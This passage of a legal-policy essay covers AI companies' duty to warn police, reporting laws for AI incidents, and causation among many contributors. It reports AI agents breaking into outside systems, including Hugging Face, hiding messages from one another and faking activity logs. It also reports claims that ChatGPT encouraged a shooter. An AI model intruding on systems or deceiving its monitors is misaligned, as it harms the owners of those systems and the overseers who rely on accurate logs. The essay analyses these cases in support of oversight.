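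The Logic reported in February that Canadian ministers had threatened to legislate through two new bills, on privacy and online harms, if OpenAI did not change its safety protocols. Geist, a Canadian law professor, preferred making companies be more open about their policies to having them report more users to the police. Publishing how many accounts a company reviews, refers and declines to refer would help in either case, because legislators could then see how often reviewers reject a colleague's advice to call the police.

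### Whether the therapist's duty extends to AI companies

OpenAI's lawyers told the court that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. That is true, but *Tarasoff* applied a general principle about special relationships, which courts have also used for hospitals, prisons and some employers. A judge could extend it to another relationship.

There are reasons to hesitate before extending a therapist's duty to warn to AI companies. A therapist has a limited number of patients, is trained to assess them and usually talks to them in person, whereas an AI company has millions of users it has never met, many of whom want help with routine tasks such as spreadsheets. No profession has agreed standards for judging violent conversations with a chatbot, so it is unclear what a company "should have determined". If OpenAI had a special relationship with every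 user, search engines and email companies might have one with their users too.

A narrower duty would avoid much of this difficulty. It would begin only when someone at the company had reviewed an account and found a serious danger. By then the company knows about a danger that hardly anyone else knows about, and it can easily warn the police. Lior considers the Tumbler Ridge case relatively straightforward because software flagged the conversations and employees reviewed them. A court would still have to accept that the company's relationship with the user was close enough to create a duty.

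*Thompson* would still be an obstacle. If no message mentioned the school, the victims were probably not readily identifiable, and the judge could reject the failure-to-warn claim under California law even if OpenAI were treated like a therapist. Under the reasoning in *Lipari*, the families could argue that students were a foreseeable class of victims, but they would need evidence from the messages of a threat to a school or to public places generally. They would also have to show that a call in June 2025 would have prevented a shooting the following February. A call might not have been enough, since the police in *Tarasoff* were warned about Poddar and released him.

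The plaintiffs also argue that ChatGPT encouraged the shooter. This argument does not depend on a special relationship, because if it is true, OpenAI did more than fail to help, and the ordinary duty not to create a risk would apply. The free-speech defence seems stronger against this claim, which concerns ChatGPT's replies to the user, than against the claim that the company should have called the police.

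Another California lawsuit resembles *Tarasoff* more closely. A woman suing as Jane Doe says ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she alleges that OpenAI had once deactivated the man's account after flagging him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that it failed to warn the people named in his chat logs. If she proves this, OpenAI could hardly claim it did not know whom to warn. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes her complaint as describing harm "directed at identifiable individuals", wording that fits the California cases.

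In Florida, by contrast, OpenAI is defending lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University by arguing that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the company's requests to dismiss the suits were still pending on 25 November 2026.

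### What companies may disclose and what they must

A company that wants to warn must also check whether the law allows it. The main American law, section 2702 of the Stored Communications Act, generally forbids companies that carry or store messages for the public from revealing their contents. But a company may give messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Canada's federal privacy law has a similar exception. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) points out that both laws permit disclosure in an emergency but don't require it.

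The American exception has limits that matter for a large attack. It covers disclosure only to government bodies, so a company could not rely on it to send a customer's messages to a threatened power company. The Act defines a government body as an American federal, state or local one, so an American company might have to give a Canadian user's messages to the FBI and let the FBI alert Canada. A plan that will take a year to carry out may not require disclosure "without delay", even if it could kill thousands of people.

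The Act may not cover conversations with a chatbot, because the company running the chatbot could count as the recipient of the messages and not just their carrier. Congress could remove the doubt by allowing disclosure of any credible plan for mass harm. A company can also warn people without repeating what a user wrote. The developer in the grid attack, for example, could have told operators that their equipment had a dangerous flaw without mentioning any customer.

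Child sexual abuse material is the main exception to this voluntary system. Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, an online provider that learns of such material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that.

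The same section says that providers do not have to monitor users or search for the material. One reason is that if the government forced companies to search private messages, courts might treat the companies as its agents and require a warrant under the Fourth Amendment. Prosecutors could then lose evidence found without one.

Congress could copy this model for threats of mass violence, but companies would find it harder to follow. An abusive image is illegal in itself, and a trained reviewer can usually recognise it. A conversation about shooting people might come from a killer, a novelist or a frightened teenager. Lawmakers would have to define how sure the reviewer must be that the threat is real.

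### False alarms

Mass murderers are so rare that even an excellent test will mostly flag innocent people. The majority in *Thompson* borrowed an example from a law review. Suppose one person in 1,000 will kill, and a test is right 95 percent of the time. Among 100,000 people, the test will catch 95 of the 100 future killers but will also flag 4,995 harmless people. Fewer than one in 50 of those flagged will kill.

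The figures are more extreme for a chatbot. Suppose a service has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning a mass killing. Its software flags 99 percent of the planners and 0.1 percent of everyone else, so it would flag about ten real cases and 100,000 false ones. Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations and pass on 90 percent of the real cases and 1 percent of the false ones.

| Stage | Real planners | Harmless users |
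|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | about 100 million |
| Flagged by software | about 10 | 100,000 |
| Referred by reviewers | about 9 | 1,000 |

The police would therefore hear about roughly 110 harmless people for every real planner. That would be a strong case against warning if the police locked up everyone on the list. *Tarasoff* likewise distinguished confining a patient from warning a victim. Suppose instead that the police only make enquiries, and that this prevents one real attack in ten. If each attack would have killed eight people, the referrals would save about seven lives, with around 140 unnecessary enquiries for each life saved. Many people would think this worthwhile if the enquiries were careful. An armed raid on a confused teenager would do much more harm than a careful enquiry.

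The severity of the threat also matters, as it does in Learned Hand's formula. If each attack would kill 1,000 people instead of eight, the same referrals would save nearly 900 lives. A company should therefore act on weaker evidence when a user seems to be making a biological weapon than when he is threatening a neighbour. But if it lowers its threshold too far, referrals will multiply, the police will have less time for each, and each warning will be less likely to prevent an attack. The concern in *Thompson* about too many warnings is most convincing here.

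Users lose privacy even when nobody calls the police, because someone has to read the conversations first. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about this, and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats. In the example above, people would read the conversations of 100,000 harmless users to find ten planners. Lior suggests letting reviewers see only conversations that an automated system has flagged. Reviewers would then not see most users' messages, although the software would still scan them all.

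### Did duty-to-warn laws increase homicides?

A duty to warn could also cause some of the violence it is meant to prevent. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws for therapists increased homicides by about 5 percent. States adopted their rules in different years, and some required warnings while others only permitted them. Edwards used a fixed-effects model to compare how homicide rates changed in a state when its law changed with how they changed elsewhere over the same period. This controls for lasting differences between states and for national trends.

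His explanation is that therapists can no longer promise to keep threats secret. Patients with violent thoughts may then avoid therapy or hide those thoughts, and therapists may avoid patients who seem dangerous. As a result, some people who would have calmed down with treatment go on to kill. In a state with 400 homicides a year, a 5 percent increase would mean 20 more deaths a year, which could easily exceed the number of people that warnings save.

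The size of the estimate is a reason to doubt it. If people who were in therapy, or would have been without the laws, commit 5 percent of all homicides, the laws would have had to double the number of killings by this group to raise the total by 5 percent. An effect that large seems unlikely, although the group's share could be higher than 5 percent.

Other changes may explain some of the increase. Many states adopted their rules during the 1980s and early 1990s, when violence linked to crack cocaine was rising at different times in different places. A fixed-effects model does not automatically separate the effect of the rules from the effect of crack. Legislators may also have adopted the rules because violence was already rising. State homicide totals don't show whether any particular killer had avoided a therapist, and researchers can disagree about whether an ambiguous court ruling made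 warnings mandatory. The study is a good reason to take the effect on patients seriously, but its 5 percent figure is too uncertain to use in setting AI policy.

The effect could also differ for a chatbot. Some troubled users confide in it, and they may lose something useful if they stop. But someone who wants help planning an attack wants a tool, and he loses it if the prospect of a police referral drives him off a hosted model, unless he switches to a model with published weights, which nobody is monitoring. Companies could reduce the harm to people seeking support by explaining clearly which conversations they refer and by involving the police only for threats to others.

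### The incentive not to look

A company could avoid a duty that begins only when it learns of a threat by reviewing fewer accounts, telling reviewers not to write down their concerns, or designing its service so that no staff can read conversations. Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness when the danger of serious harm is obvious. The duty in *Tarasoff* also partly addresses this problem, because it covers dangers that a competent therapist should have recognised, but this approach works less well for AI companies without a professional standard to judge them by.

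OpenAI might also have been in a better legal position if it had never reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account. It would be perverse if the companies that looked hardest for threats faced the most lawsuits. Legislators could protect a company from liability to the user when it reports a threat in good faith, and require the largest developers to look for a few specific dangers, such as attempts to make biological weapons or attack power stations. A general duty to search for violent thoughts would reach far more private conversations while catching far fewer people who could cause a catastrophe. Required searches would also have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment if prosecutors wanted to use what the companies found.

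### Threats against a whole population

*Tarasoff*'s basic reasoning applies even better to a threat against a city than to a threat against one person, because a warning is about as burdensome in either case and could save many more lives. The court said it would hesitate to excuse a therapist from warning the authorities about a patient's plan to assassinate the president just because the patient might not carry it out.

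The requirement of an identifiable victim does not carry over well to catastrophic threats. It makes sense when a warning is useful mainly because the victim can hide or lock the door. Residents of a large city can do little if told that someone may be planning to release a pathogen, and they might panic. But the authorities can investigate the suspect, and the owner of a threatened reservoir or power station, who is often easy to identify, can protect it. In the invented grid attack, the security firm knew which network its customer was probing, so it could have telephoned the operator. Even the majority in *Thompson* might have accepted that the operator was a readily identifiable victim.

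Imminence is also a poor test for catastrophic threats. It works for a man who has left home with a gun, but someone building a biological weapon may need months, and the best time to stop him is near the beginning. A better rule would require a company to warn when waiting for more evidence could make the attack much harder to prevent. The company would still need specific signs of a real plan, such as attempts to buy equipment or repeated efforts to get around safeguards, and not just a user's curiosity about viruses.

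Judges are unlikely to create this duty reliably. They would have to recognise a new special relationship, and in California they would also have to distinguish or overrule *Thompson*. A statute could name an agency to receive warnings, set how certain a reviewer must be before the company has to warn, and allow the company to disclose the messages. It should also require the agency to read the warnings because, as the court rightly noted in *Thompson*, a warning to police who need not act may protect nobody.

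The case for a duty to warn is simplest when the threat comes from the AI system itself. In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, the danger came from OpenAI's own agents, so a warning would not have betrayed any user's confidence. The company also would not have needed a special relationship with anyone to owe this duty, because it had created the risk. If a developer learns that its agents are attacking a hospital, it should have to tell the hospital at once, whether or not it also has to report the incident to a regulator.

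## Rules that make companies report hazards to regulators

Without a statute, a developer would usually learn whether it should have warned a hospital about its AI agents only after the hospital had sued. A reporting law can define that duty in advance. It has to state who must report, what triggers a report, who receives it, how soon, the penalty for not reporting and what the recipient must do next. The trigger is the hardest part to write. If companies report only after someone is hurt, the regulator can't prevent the first injury, but if they report every odd test result, the regulator may overlook the serious ones.

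### Chemicals, consumer goods, reactors and aircraft

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act applies to companies that make, process or distribute chemicals. If a company obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment, it must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately, though the EPA usually allows 30 days. An animal experiment that shows birth defects can be enough, even if no person has been hurt.

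Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act has a similar trigger for consumer goods. A company must report within 24 hours of having information that reasonably suggests a dangerous defect. If it is unsure, it can investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. After that, the Consumer Product Safety Commission treats the company as knowing whatever a diligent investigation would have found, so a careless investigation does not excuse a failure to report.

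The American rule for defects in nuclear plants, 10 CFR Part 21, places the duty to report on individual directors and "responsible officers" of companies that run plants or supply parts for them. A company normally has 60 days to evaluate a suspected defect and then five working days to inform the officer, who must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within two days. Officers who knowingly fail to notify it face a civil penalty themselves.

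American aviation also relies on voluntary reports. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but not TWA's. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report such mistakes confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it because pilots did not trust the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them. NASA removes the names, and the FAA waives the penalty for most unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes, and airlines must report accidents separately.

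### DuPont and General Motors

In 1981, DuPont learned that PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby, but it did not tell the EPA. Twenty years later, a lawyer for people living near the plant sent the agency the evidence. In December 2005, DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability. The penalty was the largest administrative one the EPA had ever obtained, but the whole settlement came to less than 1 percent of DuPont's profit that year. In 2017, DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours agreed to pay far more, $671 million, to settle about 3,500 lawsuits by people who had fallen ill.

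General Motors' engineers knew in the early 2000s that the ignition switch in some small cars could slip out of position, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Carmakers had five working days to tell the federal road safety agency after determining that a safety defect existed. According to prosecutors, GM knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch could be deadly, but it didn't begin the recall until February 2014. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. In May 2014, GM paid a $35 million penalty, which was the legal maximum at the time and equal to about two hours of its revenue. In September 2015, it agreed to forfeit $900 million to avoid prosecution for concealing the defect and for wire fraud.

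Both companies had a clear duty to report. Suppose reporting a defect would cost a company $20 million in repairs and lost sales, and the company sees a one-in-ten chance of getting caught if it keeps quiet. The penalty would have to exceed $200 million for reporting to be cheaper, unless the company also feared lawsuits or a damaged reputation. The GM case also shows the danger of a deadline that runs from a company's own determination, because the company can delay the deadline by putting off that decision.

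### What the AI laws require

The enacted text of California's SB 53, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes harm
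- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require that harm has already occurred. A developer that discovered its agents inside a hospital's network might therefore have no duty to report until a patient was hurt, unless the agents had also deceived the developer.

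SB 53 also leaves out some disasters. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision or escapes control. In the hypothetical attack on a power grid, which kills several hundred people, the developer might not have to report anything if the attacker closely directed the agent.

The California Assembly analysis of the bill lists amendments that limited some categories of reportable incidents to those causing actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

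New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely copies California's definition of an incident, but it sets a much shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A developer therefore can't safely wait to finish its investigation, as GM did. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that warning the police about imminent danger does not replace the 72-hour report to the state.

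Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its requirements are similar, but it adds independent audits of compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The audits could matter more than a shorter deadline, because DuPont and GM kept their evidence in files that regulators had no reason to open. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, California and New York considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

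Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. After learning that its model was involved, a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

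| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger and deadline | Near misses and internal systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic Substances Control Act, section 8(e) | Chemical companies to the EPA | Information suggesting a substantial risk; usually 30 days | Covers risks before anyone is hurt, including risks to a company's own workers |
| Consumer Product Safety Act, section 15(b) | Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to the safety commission | Information suggesting a dangerous defect; 24 hours, after up to ten working days of investigation | Covers defects before anyone is hurt, but only in products on the market |
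| 10 CFR Part 21 | Directors and responsible officers to the nuclear regulator | A defect that could create a substantial safety hazard; two days after the officer learns of it | Covers defects before an accident, in plants and in parts supplied to them |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, controllers and others to NASA | Any unsafe event; voluntary, but within ten days to avoid a penalty | Mostly near misses |
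| California SB 53 | Frontier developers to the Office of Emergency Services | Discovery of a critical safety incident; 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger | Few near misses, mainly deception by a model; internal use covered |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers to an office of the Department of Financial Services | Reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred; 72 hours, and the same 24-hour rule | As in California |
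| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers to the state | Similar to California and New York | Similar, with independent audits of compliance |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of the most powerful models to the Commission's AI Office | Learning that a model was involved in a serious incident; two to 15 days under the code | Few near misses; unclear for a model that is not yet on the market |

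All four older systems let companies report hazards before they cause harm, but the AI laws mostly require reports only afterwards. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have nothing to report in California until someone was injured. Reporting only after people are hurt doesn't fit the laws' stated purpose. According to the New York State Senate text, incident reports should let the government monitor effectively if models develop capabilities that may threaten the public.

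SB 53 covers internal systems better. An incident can be reportable even if the developer never released the model, and the report must state whether the incident involved internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries might warn officials of a danger before an incident occurs, but they cover only the risks the developer decided to assess.

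### How long the 2026 incidents took to reach anyone

#### Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI says it worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the attack had qualified as a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it in California. If New York's rule had been in force, it would have set a deadline of 23 July.

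California did not require a report. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the deception category could have applied.

There is a reasonable case that SB 53's reporting rule did apply. Mission Local reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. They did this during a cybersecurity test, but the law's exception covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and this test was not. The state could still answer that the deception did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophic harm, as the law defines it. Snow testified about two weeks before outside investigators published their findings, so his office had to make this judgment without their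 report.

The EU code might have required notice by 25 July, five days after OpenAI identified its agents. But the AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by the harm it causes, and OpenAI could have argued that the rule did not yet cover an unreleased model. The Commission also could not impose fines until 2 August.

A rule like section 8(e) could have required OpenAI to give notice earlier, since it had detected irregular activity in May. Because disclosure was voluntary, OpenAI could limit the outside investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. At its request, they also agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had investigated and responded. Nobody outside the company can tell whether what it saw in May reasonably suggested a substantial risk, because they don't know what it saw. A compulsory report could have answered that question.

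#### Australia's Medicare portal

The incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took place in June. The company knew about it in August, but the Australian government heard only on 10 September, so the company took between 10 and 40 days to report it. Even if it found out on 31 August, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 3 September and a five-day deadline on 5 September. The company might still have met California's 15-day deadline.

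None of the American state laws would have helped Australia much, because they require reports to an American state. SB 53 lets California pass reports to its own legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government, but it doesn't provide for telling a foreign government or the organisation attacked by an agent. Australian privacy law requires the organisation that holds the data to give notice of a serious breach, but a health agency would have to notice the breach before it could report it.

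#### Anthropic and Google

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed incidents that had begun in April, 91 to 120 days earlier. Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, Google confirmed an incident from May, at least three months after it happened.

These gaps may include time when the companies did not know what had happened. A 15-day deadline would have passed by 15 June if Google had known by the end of May, but Google might not have been late if it found out only in September. Every deadline in the AI laws depends on what the developer knows or reasonably believes, so these laws also reward a company for not looking. Legislators could borrow the consumer safety rule and treat a developer as knowing what a competent check of its records would have shown.

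The incidents at Anthropic were not reportable under SB 53 either, according to Mission Local. They probably would not be reportable in New York, which has a shorter deadline, because they would fall outside the definition there too. The EU's five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches comes closest to covering the incidents at both companies, but it would apply only if the breaches were serious enough.

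Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI has asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or under evaluation. The extension would remove any argument that an unfinished model falls outside the law. But it would not have made the Hugging Face attack reportable unless legislators also dropped the requirement of injury or catastrophic risk. A simpler rule would require companies to report every confirmed case of an AI agent gaining access to someone else's computer system without permission. Companies could apply that rule without estimating the chance of 50 deaths.

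### Objections to compulsory reports

#### Flooding the regulator

A broad reporting trigger could overwhelm the regulator with trivial reports. In 1991, the EPA offered to cap penalties at $1 million for each company that handed over studies it should already have reported under section 8(e). Companies sent in more than 10,000. The number was so large because companies had failed to report for years, and the agency could hardly have been better off without the studies.

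AI regulators would start with far fewer companies. If ten frontier developers each reported one near miss a day and an analyst needed two hours per report, the 3,650 reports a year would take 7,300 hours, or about four full-time jobs. A state could afford this, but New York wasn't ready for it. Its new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

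Sorting reports by urgency would help. A developer could report break-ins immediately and send minor near misses in a monthly batch, with a count of each kind. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, treat this sorting as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also think the state needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Underreporting currently seems a bigger danger than overreporting.

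#### Self-incrimination

Companies may hesitate to give regulators a document that a prosecutor or injured person could use against them. The US constitutional protection against compelled self-incrimination covers people but not corporations, so a developer can't refuse to report on that ground. An officer who is personally required to report, as under the nuclear rule, has a better argument for refusing. But in *California v. Byers* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required drivers to stop and identify themselves after an accident, partly because the law was meant to regulate traffic rather than catch criminals.

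A company may still write as little as it can in its report. Under the consumer product rules, a company can report a possible defect while denying that the defect exists. An AI law could go further and stop claimants from using the report as evidence, while still letting them use the underlying logs and emails. Victims would lose very little, since without the report they might not know which records to ask for.

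Waiving penalties entirely, as the FAA does for pilots, would be too generous to a developer. A mistake that a pilot reports has usually endangered the pilot too, whereas a company may have saved money by taking the risk. The aviation model suits individual engineers better. A developer's employees could report near misses in confidence to a body outside both the company and the regulator. That body would remove the names and look for patterns.

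#### Secrecy

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. This is reasonable, because a detailed account of an attack could help someone repeat it. But the only information the state must publish regularly is an annual report, starting in January 2027, with anonymised and aggregated information. Because few companies train frontier models, an anonymised report must either be vague or let readers guess which company it describes.

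Secrecy also stops other developers from learning about hazards, and similar secrecy led to the 92 deaths on the TWA flight. Chris Painter of METR told senators in September that public information about the Hugging Face attack could help the wider industry learn, and several of them supported more public reporting, according to Krishnan. A regulator can usually wait to publish the details until the problem is fixed. It could alert other developers and possible victims within days, publish a short summary within a few months and withhold only what an attacker could use.

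States don't have to share the AI safety reports they receive with one another. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that New York's financial regulator could share them through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. This would be quicker than building a new system, and it would let a state with few specialists rely on another state's analysis.

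#### Reports to officials who cannot act

The federal road safety agency also had a chance to find the GM defect. In 2007, one of its officials proposed investigating why airbags in the affected cars were not inflating. The agency decided against it, and the recall came more than six years later. The problem was the agency's poor decision, since it already had the power to investigate and order recalls.

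California's Office of Emergency Services has much less power. It must review the reports that developers submit, and it may review those from the public. SB 53 doesn't require it to reply, investigate or warn anyone, and doesn't let it order a developer to suspend a model. Under the law, the attorney general can sue for penalties over a company's failure to comply, but not over the danger it reported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

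Reporting a hazard to an office without enforcement powers can still help. NASA can't ground an aircraft, but it passes reports of urgent hazards to the FAA and the airlines. California could do something similar if the law required its office to assess each serious report within a day or two, tell any organisation at risk and refer the case to a body that could order a repair. The European Commission already both receives reports and has the power to restrict or recall a model. No US statute yet gives a federal agency both roles, so a developer could meet every reporting deadline in California and New York while the model it had reported stayed in use.

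## Tracing responsibility when many parties contributed

A regulator may learn from a hazard report what went wrong, but a court or an inquiry still has to decide who was responsible. In the invented attack on a power grid, this is hard because several parties could have prevented the blackout and each can blame the others. The problem would be different if the attacker had used one of three rival models and then wiped his computer, because nobody could tell which developer's model he had used. Some harm also builds up from acts that each do almost nothing, so there is no single event to investigate.

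Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this slow kind of danger "accumulative". She contrasts it with "decisive" risk, in which one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system turning the world's resources to its own goal, wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the accumulative case, smaller disruptions weaken society for years until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In her scenario, set in 2040, fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has removed nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals control networks of hacked household devices. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents, causing the collapse of societies that might once have coped.

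Investigators might find the people behind that cyberattack, but thousands of companies, officials and users would have helped make it so destructive. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends central control of the most advanced systems to prevent decisive disasters, and a network of regulators who share data about their own sectors to detect accumulative ones. Her scenario is a thought experiment, so it shows how such a collapse could happen but not how likely it is.

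Harm can also come from the way several AI systems interact. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) notes that the cause of such harm may not be traceable to any one system. Chin draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small failures in a complex, tightly connected system combine into a disaster even though each part seems to work. If ten companies' AI purchasing agents all reacted to one false report of a medicine shortage by hoarding the medicine, hospitals could run out even though each agent had followed reasonable instructions.

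### Many hands and responsibility gaps

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government. Because many officials contribute to a policy, it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each official separately, by what that person contributed, knew and was free to do. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that is unfair if the person could not have known what subordinates were doing. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that gives individuals little reason to behave differently.

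For example, on 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer who should have checked them had left for the bridge, and the captain assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. Managers ashore had turned down captains' requests for a warning light. On Thompson's approach, the crewman is responsible for failing at one task on one evening. The managers seem more to blame, because they had already heard about the danger and could have reduced it cheaply on every voyage.

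When many parties contribute to a harm, there are too many candidates for blame. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines could create the opposite problem, where no one can fairly be blamed. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person can control it and predict what it will do. A learning system changes as it gains experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict it. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame them for what they could not control, and called the result a "responsibility gap".

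One reply is that people can control a risk without being able to predict a particular act. A dog's owner doesn't know when the dog will bite, but decides whether to keep it on a lead. OpenAI's staff may not have foreseen that the company's agents would attack Hugging Face, but they decided how securely to isolate the agents during the test. A person can be held responsible for choosing to run an unpredictable system.

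Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci replied in 2021 that there are four gaps: in blame, in people's ability to explain their actions to one another, in accountability to the public, and in the duty to prevent future harm. Each needs its own remedy. Strict liability can make a company compensate victims even if nobody deserves blame, and a statute can name the person who must keep records or shut a system down. A gap in blame may remain, and it might be right to leave it open. John Danaher warned in 2016 that people who want someone to punish for a robot's actions may pick a scapegoat.

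These replies assume there is an owner or maker to find. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If volunteers around the world wrote its code, there may be no company to sue either. Leibo and colleagues suggest borrowing from maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owners are out of reach. A court could similarly treat the agent as a legal person for this limited purpose, and seize its funds or stop its software.

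The comparison with ships is only partly reassuring. A ship is valuable and a court can hold it in place, whereas an AI agent may have little money and many copies. Companies could also move risky work to agents with no money, which is one reason to keep makers and owners liable whenever anyone can find them. Legal action against the agent itself, used only as a last resort, would at least let a court stop a harmful system that nobody owns.

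### Where the but-for test fails

Before making a party pay for harm, a court usually asks whether the harm would have happened without that party's conduct. This but-for test works badly when more than one cause was sufficient. Suppose two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, reach it together. If either fire had been absent, the other would still have destroyed the house, so under the test neither caused the damage. In 1920, Minnesota's highest court considered a similar case, in which a railway's fire had merged with another, and held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a "material or substantial element" in the destruction.

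That phrase gives juries little guidance. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré had worked out a more exact test by 1959, and the American legal scholar Richard Wright later developed it and named it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, an act is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that really existed and were enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without that act. The first fire, the dry timber and the wind were together enough to burn the house, but the timber and wind alone were not. The first fire was therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so was the second. Wright (2001) compares NESS with the tests in the Restatements.

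The test also works when no contribution is sufficient alone. Suppose a hospital's computer system crashes if it receives a million requests a minute, and 15 companies each run AI agents that send it 100,000 a minute. The total is 1.5 million, so the system would still have crashed if any one company had sent nothing, and under the but-for test none of them caused the crash. But crashing the system required ten companies, and any ten would have been enough. Each company was a necessary member of some group of ten, so all 15 were causes.

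A developer could use the but-for test to argue that the attacker would otherwise have used a rival's model. The NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test blocks this defence because the rival's model played no part in the actual attack. When setting damages, a court might still consider what the victims would have suffered anyway.

Either test is harder to apply when two parties each omitted a precaution, a problem Wright discusses in a separate section. For example, a developer might supply a faulty alarm that the deployer never switches on. Neither repairing the alarm nor switching it on would have prevented the loss by itself, since the alarm had to be both working and on. One could treat the two failures like the two fires and call both causes. Or one could say that the fault never had a chance to take effect, so only the deployer caused the loss. The first answer seems better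 policy, since otherwise a developer would escape responsibility for its carelessness whenever its customers were careless too.

NESS would also count someone who had sent the hospital a single request as a cause, because that request would complete a set of exactly a million. A court can therefore use the test to identify who contributed, but it needs another way to decide how much each should pay.

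### What courts do when nobody knows who did it

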